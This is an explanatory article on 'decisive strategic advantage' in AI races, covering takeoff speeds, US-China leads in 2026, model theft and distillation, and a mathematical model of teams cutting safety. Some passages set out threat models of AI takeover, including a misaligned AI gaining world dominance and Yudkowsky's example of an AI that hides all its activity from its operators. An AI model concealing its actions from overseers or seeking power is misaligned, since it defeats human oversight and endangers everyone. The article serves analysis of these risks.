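# Decisive strategic advantage and the race between AI developers

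## What a decisive strategic advantage is

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to ask whether one machine intelligence project might get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future. Researchers who work on keeping advanced AI under human control adopted the idea, and government strategists now debate it too, usually in other terms. Some conclude that the United States must build the most powerful AI before China does, while others conclude that a race for this advantage would be a disaster for everyone in it, including the winner.

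Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as "a level of technological and other advantages" that would enable a project "to achieve complete world domination". The other advantages could include money, allies, secrecy or luck. A project that has a DSA may never use it. Because the domination must be complete, the project must be able to overcome every rival at once, including countries with nuclear weapons.

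Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the period. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in an online reference work, points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction. A country that can annihilate its enemies does not dominate them if they can annihilate it in return.

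### Advantages that fall short

A lead is the time by which one developer or state is ahead of the next, and even a very long lead can fail to give a decisive strategic advantage. China kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years. The monopoly brought in a great deal of money, but China could not use silk to defeat other countries' armies or to stop those countries from raising them.

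A first-mover advantage is any benefit from being first, however small or brief. The Soviet Union gained prestige by putting the first satellite into orbit in 1957, but the United States launched its own about four months later.

Ordinary military superiority also falls short. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure, and in Mateusz's judgement it failed in all three. That is harsh on Iraq, where the invasion did remove the government. Still, the cases show that an advantage is of little use if its holder won't accept the consequences of using it, which the definition doesn't mention. The United States could have used far more force in Vietnam, but it would not accept the loss of life and the risk of a wider war.

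Nobody has ever dominated the whole world, so every historical example of a DSA is partial. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a thread from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Cortés and later Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases had contributed much to these victories and that local rebels had joined the Spanish in large numbers. Years later the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo added that an AI would have local help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. That is a fair answer, but if diseases and allies decided the outcome, then Spanish technology alone was not a DSA, and an AI's technology alone might not be one either.

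### Why AI is the usual candidate

Developers train current AI systems by running learning programs over very large amounts of data on specialised chips. Compute is the computing power needed to train a model and then run it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans in nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and notes that a few people think it already exists. If they are right, AGI in their sense clearly does not give anyone control of the world.

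Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues write that it may exceed us by as much as we exceed frogs or fieldmice. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Takeoff could last days or decades.

The link between these concepts and world domination is usually an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who expect a DSA, which it calls the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI can do most AI research, progress is no longer limited by the supply of human experts. Shortages of chips or energy may also ease if AI helps to design and build better hardware. The best AI then makes the fastest progress, so a developer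 with a slight lead extends it until rivals cannot catch up. The leader uses its AI to build military power, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that stop any remaining retaliation, drone swarms and fully automated factories, until it can easily disarm its rivals.

Each step could fail separately. According to Rendall and colleagues, sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. Much also depends on timing, because a lead of a few months gives little advantage in a takeoff that lasts decades.

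### Who could hold one

In most strategy writing, the actor that would gain the advantage is a state, in practice the United States or China. A state already has an army, and it can take over companies on its own territory. Bostrom expected governments to do this with any project they thought was close to takeoff, if they noticed in time.

A company would therefore have to overcome its own government before it could dominate any other. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors that the firms with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", according to a pitch document that Amadori and colleagues quote. This appears to be a claim about the market. To gain a DSA, a company would also have to turn its better models into power over people with guns.

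A small group inside a state or company could also gain a decisive strategic advantage, because far fewer people may decide what a system does than build it. Bostrom's example is the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators. The military controlled them, the government directed the military, and the government answered to voters. AI could shorten that chain, because a few executives or officials who directly command very capable systems would need far less cooperation from everyone else. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a danger alongside takeover by AI.

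An AI system could also hold a DSA itself. The alignment problem is that training shapes what a system does, but developers cannot be sure what goals it will pursue once it is more capable than they are. The power would lie more immediately in the system than in the project that built it, a point Bostrom considered of paramount importance. A developer could win the race, lose control of the system and end up as powerless as the losers. An AI would also have advantages over a human group in a conspiracy, because its parts need not have wishes of their own and it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. An AI could do terrible damage without a DSA, however. As Mateusz observes, a system might be able to wreck civilisation and still be useless to a government that wants to reorder the world in its favour.

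### From a DSA to a singleton

A successful holder might create a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The concept is older than the DSA. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory.

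A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that stays mostly out of sight, or even a moral code that enforces itself because everyone who follows it favours others who do. Any of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. When an ordinary state ruins itself, its neighbours can overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees or serve as a model for reform. The danger of a bad singleton is that it has no neighbours to do any of this. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton by some route.

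The holder of a DSA may choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage for a time. A commenter in Grace's reading group doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942 and might have kept fighting after losing a few cities. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured launching or threatening a first strike while the monopoly lasted. The United States instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and no great power could have vetoed penalties for cheating. Stalin rejected the plan because he expected the Soviet Union to be outvoted.

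Bostrom lists reasons why people in such a position hold back. States rarely gamble everything on a chance of much more. They rule out some acts whatever the gain, and revolutions seldom turn out as their leaders planned. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the remaining twenty-five. Finally, taking over could be very destructive, and in the 1940s it would have meant nuclear war. Bostrom worries that a superintelligent AI might have none of these inhibitions, and that a big enough technological lead would let humans take over without such destruction too. Whether an AI would lack these inhibitions depends on what goals it ends up with, which Bostrom does not establish.

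Military writers also use the term "singleton", sometimes loosely. Zweibelson (2023), in a Marine Corps University journal, describes a possible war between those who have a functioning AI singleton and those who are trying to build one. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton has no rivals capable of fighting it, so this war would break out before a singleton existed, over whether a DSA was about to become permanent.

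### Why rivals race

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer or state to move faster and spend less on safety because others may get there first. Two ideas from the study of conflict explain most of this pressure.

One is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries can each develop AI carefully or race. If both are careful, both do fairly well. But racing wins the lead if the other side is careful, and being careful means losing if the other side races. Racing looks better in either case, so both race, and both end up worse off than if they had been careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute this view to advocates of racing and then dispute it. Philip Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, finds a worse outcome in a single-round version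 between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both sides have an incentive to sabotage each other.

A security dilemma can arise without greed. A state takes steps to make itself safer, its neighbour cannot tell whether those steps are defensive and responds in kind, and both become less safe. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes the problem worse because inspectors cannot count AI capability as they can planes and missiles, and attempts to measure it are often very inaccurate. They see the same dilemma between humans and a misaligned AI, since each side might expect the other to move against it and so have a reason to move first.

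A winner-takes-all prize makes both dilemmas worse. In most competitions, the runner-up loses some money or standing and tries again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that there is no such thing as a GDP race, because growth has no finish line. A DSA provides one, and it also removes the loser's chance to catch up. A country that would happily be careful may therefore race on a fairly slight suspicion that its rival is not being careful. A DSA also adds a deadline to the security dilemma. Scott Alexander compares this to nuclear weapons in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. In his example, a country that learns its enemy will have the bomb next year can give in or try something desperate now, and a country that already has the bomb is tempted to use it before its monopoly ends.

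*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a formal model of the choice between racing and a moratorium, in which the size of the winner's advantage is one of several variables. In this model, even a purely selfish state can have reason to stop if the expected harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence is greater than the expected benefit of supremacy.

These pressures can all arise even if a DSA is impossible, because people only have to believe that one, or some weaker advantage, is possible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Advice given in an exercise has no real consequences, and real officials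 might be more cautious.

### The same idea in other words

Many people rely on the idea without using Bostrom's term. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted "a decisive economic and military advantage" in *Situational Awareness: The free world must prevail* (2024). Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warned a US Senate subcommittee about a "decisive wonder weapon". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, describe a race driven by the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". A first-mover advantage is a modest concept, but one that is overwhelming and enduring is close to a DSA. Other papers refer to a "decisive military advantage", or simply to winning the race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version,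 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Mateusz treats the phrases used by the leading advocates as equivalent to a DSA. That is right for Aschenbrenner but more doubtful for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. Amodei also wanted the coalition to win countries over by sharing the benefits of AI, and a power capable of complete world domination would not need to bargain.

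### What a case for racing has to assume

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the usual argument for racing into four premises:

1. AGI, or some other very powerful form of AI, is technically feasible soon.
2. Controlling it while competitors do not gives the controller a DSA.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that DSA.
4. Some other actor is racing already, or probably will.

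The argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all four together only about a 41% chance. They are not really independent, since anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon has a reason to accept both the premise that AGI is near and the one about a DSA. But the calculation shows that the four premises can be unlikely to all be true even if each is likely on its own.

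Opinion has moved towards the racers' view that AGI is near. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts together gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues say that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

The word "controlling" in the premise about the DSA adds a second assumption, that people can control superintelligence. According to Amadori and colleagues, this assumption divides believers in dominance from people who expect superintelligence to escape human control and perhaps wipe out humanity. The two camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. The premise also depends on what the competitors have. An AI that would overwhelm today's armies might not overwhelm a rival whose own AI is only slightly worse.

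People usually defend the premise about who wins by citing the fear that an authoritarian state would permanently entrench its rule over everyone else. That fear is serious, and it is also a reason to ask who would be in charge inside the winning country. Even if a democracy won a decisive strategic advantage, control of it could end up with a small group that no longer needs voters.

Acting on the assumption that others are racing can cause them to race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whose criticism Mateusz relays, found that the commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to seek a decisive advantage through AGI. As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to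 superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it into doing so.

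## How long a lead would have to be

Bostrom based chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* on comparing the first project's lead with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before a second one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will be far enough ahead to overpower the rest. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

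To estimate how long leads usually are, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 month |
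| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 months |

All these gaps are longer than a takeoff lasting days and shorter than one lasting decades. The second country often had help from spies and published research, and it already knew that the technology could work. The three short gaps come from the first generation of big rockets, which both countries had already spent years developing. Leading AI developers are in a similar position because they train similar models on similar chips, so the short gaps may be the better guide for AI.

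### Why a lead might grow

A lead can become more valuable during the takeoff. Bostrom expresses the speed of progress as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. After that, each improvement increases the effort that goes into the next one.

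Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three months after it, and one project starts six months ahead of another. The leader reaches the crossover in month 9 and superintelligence in month 12. The follower reaches the crossover in month 15. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a DSA, even though the two takeoffs overlap. Any lead of more than three months would have the same result in this example, because the leader would reach superintelligence before the follower reached the crossover.

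Bostrom also gives a curve on which steady human effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months before the crossover, with recalcitrance falling as capability rises. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way after the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows about a thousandfold in just under 18 months. If a second project follows the same curve and stays exactly six months behind, the leader is about a quarter more capable than the follower when the leader reaches the crossover, and about 260 times as capable when the leader has grown a thousandfold.

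The result depends heavily on recalcitrance, or how hard a system is to improve. Bostrom offered the curve only as an illustration. If improvements became harder to find as the easy ones ran out, the same six-month lead would give a much smaller advantage.

Followers can also shorten a lead by copying the leader. Bostrom compares them to cyclists who ride in the shelter of the one in front, but lose it if they drop too far back. A developer that falls far behind may likewise no longer be able to understand or use what the leader is doing. Secrecy can also preserve a lead, though not forever. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of modern encryption in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978.

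### The slow-takeoff objection

The economist Robin Hanson objected that any one project has only a tiny share of the world's researchers and money. To overtake everyone else combined, it would have to innovate faster than they do, and Hanson could not see what would make that possible. Better software helps everyone who has it to write better software, and a project that keeps its improvements secret gives up the income from selling them. Hanson thinks of intelligence as a large collection of separate skills, most of which need their own improvements, so a single discovery would not be enough.

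Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in Katja Grace's reading group that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Even a 10,000-fold increase, he argued, would leave it with only a modest share of world output. He also thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it seize theirs. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise.

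Christiano expected a slower takeoff. By his definition in a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, this means that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is misleading, because a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which the world economy has never come close to. In such a takeoff, a DSA would have to overcome stronger rivals. By the time anyone had overwhelmingly powerful AI, other developers would have had very powerful AI for years and used it to strengthen their economies and defences.

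Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that a company that developed AGI commercially would probably license copies to others, and that a slow takeoff could give competitors time to catch up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a fast takeoff, replied that a system with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of what is in a human brain, but they have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. In one of his examples, an AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators has good reason to behave, while an AI that can hide all of it is free to act. The second AI might come only two hours after the first.

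The concealment example shows that a small improvement can have a very large effect, but it is weaker as an argument about leads, because a rival that is a month behind will make the same improvement a month later. To gain a DSA, the leader has to do something irreversible during that month. Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligence could do so in far less time, so the argument again depends on how fast the takeoff is.

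### Why a short lead might still be enough

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even so, Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project or a single AI would be able to take over the world.

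The argument starts from the military advantage that thirty years of progress gave in the industrial age. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. In a dogfight, a modern plane could shoot down planes from thirty years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. Kokotajlo guesses that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world. That seems high, since its tanks and aircraft would soon have needed fuel and parts that the world of 1910 could not supply. Still, a country thirty years ahead of all the others would have been extremely dangerous.

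Kokotajlo reasons that if progress is faster, the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage shrinks in proportion, from thirty years to three years if progress is 10 times faster, or to about four months if it is 100 times faster. Leads of that length are common in technology.

The leader would also have to keep its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo argues that AI may speed up research enormously without speeding up leaks and spying as much, because these depend on people. A spy has to get a job at the company and win the trust of colleagues, and an employee who wants to sell secrets has to find a buyer. If research runs ten times faster and secrets get out about as often as before, the leader makes ten times as much progress between leaks. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

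The leader also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors had been covering large losses at AI companies for years. Kokotajlo said he was unsure about the leaks, because new AI tools might make spying easier or harder.

If research runs at ten times its normal speed, six months produces five years of normal progress. At a hundred times, it produces fifty years. Kokotajlo writes that a six-month lead would be like one of 15 to 150 years, but the multipliers in the same post give 5 to 50. The difference matters because the historical argument depends on a lead of thirty years. A six-month lead would be worth that much only if research ran at sixty times normal speed. At ten times normal speed, the leader would need a lead of three years.

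### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the main argument because of a different mistake. He had treated a lead in ideas and a lead in time as the same thing.

Suppose the leader has a stock of secret ideas that its rival would need three years to rediscover at today's speed. Then published research makes everyone ten times faster. The rival now needs less than four months to rediscover them. The lead required for a DSA has shrunk from thirty years to three, but the leader's own lead has also shrunk tenfold, so the leader is no closer to a DSA.

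Kokotajlo illustrates this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Projects that rely only on their own discoveries behave this way, and so do Bostrom's two projects. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. The wind stands for published discoveries, which help the follower as much as the leader.

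The arithmetic about six months and five years is therefore correct only if the lead is still six months after research has sped up. A leader that produces most of the new ideas itself might stay that far ahead, but one that depends mainly on public research would have to widen its lead in ideas about tenfold to do so.

One reader suggested that the argument might still hold because spying is slow, which would let the leader hoard more ideas between leaks. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help but was not sure it would help enough. Kokotajlo still thought a DSA was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change, and guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. The 30% is not based on a calculation, but it is useful because it draws attention to the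 share of progress that stays inside one company.

Christiano was less opposed to the conclusion than Kokotajlo had supposed. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. They still disagreed about companies. Kokotajlo imagined that a company might gain control of the US government through lobbying and activism backed by advanced AI, rather than by fighting it.

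### Whether the leader needs a threshold or a gap

A lead in time also has to create a difference in what the two sides can do. Scott Alexander, in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, contrasts nuclear weapons with stealth bombers. A country either had the atomic bomb or had only ordinary bombs, because nobody could build a slightly worse version that destroyed half a city. But when the United States developed stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were slightly worse and slightly less stealthy. Alexander thinks AI is like stealth bombers except in the most extreme scenarios, so a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI.

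Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum develop the same distinction by numbering levels of AI capability. An AI at level 30 might give its owner a DSA over a rival at level 15 but not over one at level 29. If every level is like this, a developer could not get a DSA just by reaching a particular level first. It would have to get far ahead of its rivals and stay there. People who want to race seem to assume instead that there is some level at which AI gives its owner a DSA over everyone with weaker AI, including a rival just one level below.

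The levels have no units, but they help connect the two arguments. Suppose developers reach a new level every three months and the leader is nine months, or three levels, ahead. At that pace, it would need a lead of almost four years to be fifteen levels ahead. If research became five times faster and the lead remained nine months, the gap would be fifteen levels. Acceleration alone can therefore make a lead decisive, but only if the lead in calendar time holds, which was the weak point in Kokotajlo's original argument.

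Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to doubt that a wide gap would open up. First, military strength depends on having large numbers of weapons, such as drones, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Second, they cite work by Ding and Dafoe (2023) on earlier general-purpose technologies, which makes it look rather unlikely that AI advances would quickly lead to military dominance.

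Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the other reason from Brundage and Werner (2025). If each further increase in computing power and data yields less than the last, advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it. Better algorithms could offset this, especially if each generation of AI found larger efficiency gains for the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave this open, and only modestly lower their estimate of what a country gains by racing alone. RAND has also modelled the economic question of when a temporary technological lead becomes a lasting constraint on a rival's ability to compete.

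How much a small lead matters depends on whether a decisive advantage requires crossing a threshold or opening a wide gap over the follower. If crossing a threshold is enough, even a lead of weeks could be decisive, provided that the leader can act within those weeks. If the leader needs a wide gap, the follower can prevent a decisive advantage by staying fairly close, even without catching up.

### Theft and distillation

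A follower can stay close by stealing the leader's model. Training produces the numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that, on a widely used five-level security scale, only the highest level can reliably keep out a well-resourced state that makes the theft a top priority. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to get them to four or five.

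This weakens Kokotajlo's point about the slowness of spying. Kokotajlo treats secrets as separate ideas, each of which has to leak or be rediscovered. A stolen AI model contains the results of all the ideas that went into it, whether or not the thief understands them. Even if thefts were rare, a single one could therefore eliminate a lead of several years.

A follower that stole the leader's model would still need enough chips to run it and enough skill to improve it. If research were running at ten times its normal pace and the follower took three months to put the model to work, the leader would have made two and a half years of ordinary progress in that time. Theft would therefore bring the follower much closer to the leader, but not level with it. The leader could also use its AI to find and fix weaknesses in its security, so the follower might not be able to steal from it again.

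Distillation lets a developer imitate much of what a rival's model does without breaking into the rival's systems, at a fraction of the original development cost. The developer sends the rival's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention accusations that a developer had done this through the ordinary access that a rival sold to its customers.

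Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. A leader could prevent it by keeping its best model to itself, but would then lose the income from selling access, which is the cost of secrecy that Hanson pointed out. It could also try to identify and block customers who are copying its model, though this would be difficult because their questions may look much like anyone else's.

### Leads in 2026

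The United States was ahead of China in 2026, but the size of its lead depends on the unit. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives estimates by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of Bloomberg. The performance gap between American and Chinese models had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. It was 9% in May and 6% in June, when GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models program largely by themselves. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, though this figure may not be comparable with Bloomberg's.

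In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. If the crackdown widens the gap, that will be evidence that distillation had been keeping it narrow.

A developer can score within 3% of the leader on a test and still be nine months behind, because even a large improvement adds only a few points when models are close to the maximum score. Neither figure measures how much the difference would matter in a war.

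The nine-month gap also limits how far ahead any one company can be. If the leading company is American and the best Chinese developer is nine months behind it, its nearest rival anywhere is at most nine months behind. The leader's margin is probably much smaller, because several strong American companies are in the race. A country might therefore have a useful lead while none of its companies did, and the government might have to bring the companies together to exploit that lead fully.

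Whether a nine-month lead would be enough depends on which argument is right. In Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff, nine months is three times as long as the explosive phase, so the leader would gain a DSA. By Kokotajlo's historical standard, nine months would have to be worth thirty years, so research would have to run at forty times its normal speed. At ten times normal speed, nine months would be worth seven and a half years, which is a serious military advantage but far less than that standard requires.

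Even a tenfold speed-up is a demanding assumption. If AI did nine-tenths of the work on a research project instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the project would go ten times faster. For a fortyfold speed-up, waiting for human decisions and experiments could take no more than 2.5% of the original time. AI could therefore write almost all of a company's code without speeding up its research nearly this much.

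The performance figures are indirect evidence of whether an intelligence explosion was already under way. If AI had been speeding up research at the leading American companies much more than elsewhere, their advantage should have grown, but by Bloomberg's measure it shrank in the first half of 2026. This evidence is fairly weak, because AI may have been speeding up research in both countries and public tests do not cover unreleased models. The pressures that Ahmed names could also widen the American lead without an intelligence explosion, by making it harder for Chinese developers to buy chips and copy rivals.

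## A mathematical model of teams that cut safety to win

The size of a lead also affects how careful the leader can be, because a close rival may overtake a developer that stops to check its work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this problem, which later papers on AI races have extended and disputed.

### The rules of the race

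Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which represents its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

Score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that team's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. The losers' safety levels have no effect on the risk.

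Capability and safety are on the same scale, and a team that gives up every precaution adds 1 to its score. If giving them all up would save a team ten months, a capability gap of 0.1 is equivalent to a one-month lead.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it loses because another team won. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

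### How safe the leader can be

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest follower by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. The follower then compares two expected payoffs:

- If it overtakes, its own AI succeeds with a probability of just under s − Δ, and success is worth 1, so it expects almost s − Δ.
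- If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and that is worth 1 − e to the follower, so it expects s(1 − e).

The follower stays behind if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to:

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ / e, or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. This is the highest level at which the follower does not overtake it, and a lower level would add risk without any benefit.

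With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. The follower gains nothing from the leader's success, so it would accept almost any risk to win. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.2 and the chance of disaster falls to 80%. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.1 whether it overtakes or stays behind. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4 instead, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3, compared with 0.2 from staying behind.

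The more capable team wins in all these cases, as it would have if both had taken every precaution, so competition changes only how dangerous the AI is.

The chance of disaster depends on the leader's gap over its nearest rival, which may not be the rival that politicians worry about. If giving up all precautions saves ten months, a country nine months ahead of its only rival has a gap of 0.9. The chance of disaster is then 10%, even at maximum enmity. But if the leading company has a domestic competitor one month behind, the chance is 90% at the same enmity. Two companies in one country may well have less to fear from each other, which would lower the risk.

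### How a decisive prize raises enmity

In the model, whoever finishes first gets the whole prize. This assumption is natural if the first powerful AI brings a decisive strategic advantage, but strange if it brings only a few years of strong sales.

A DSA also raises enmity. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that enmity has two sources. One is existing hostility. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain rather than Germany. The other is how much power the technology gives the winner. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to take many risks to build a new fighter jet first, because coming second would do them little harm.

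Enmity is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured against winning. Suppose a team would lose 100 in a disaster and 10 if a rival succeeded. Its enmity is 0.1, and with a gap of 0.1 the leader can take every precaution. If the rival's success would bring a DSA and the team would lose 80 as a result, enmity rises to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls to 0.125, and the chance of disaster is 87.5%.

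Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the model, even low enmity can produce a risk that high. With a gap of 0.1, an enmity of 0.12 produces a 17% chance of disaster.

The same fraction implies that people who expect a worse disaster should race less, since a larger loss from disaster lowers enmity. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which both sides race however large the catastrophe would be, because the shared catastrophe cancels out when each side compares its options. The models differ on whether a side can reduce the risk by holding back. It can't if its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI anyway.

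Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses their model to study another option, in which companies promise in advance to share extremely large profits.

### Three levels of information

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability matter much more than what a team gains by cutting safety. The researchers then compare three situations.

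In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains εse/µ. But there is a 1/n chance that it would have won anyway, in which case the cut only adds a risk of ε. This lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). Doubling either the enmity or the number of teams therefore halves the safety level, unless it is already at its maximum of 1.

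If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Strong teams are careful because they expect to win anyway. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader chooses Δ/e, as before.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
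| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
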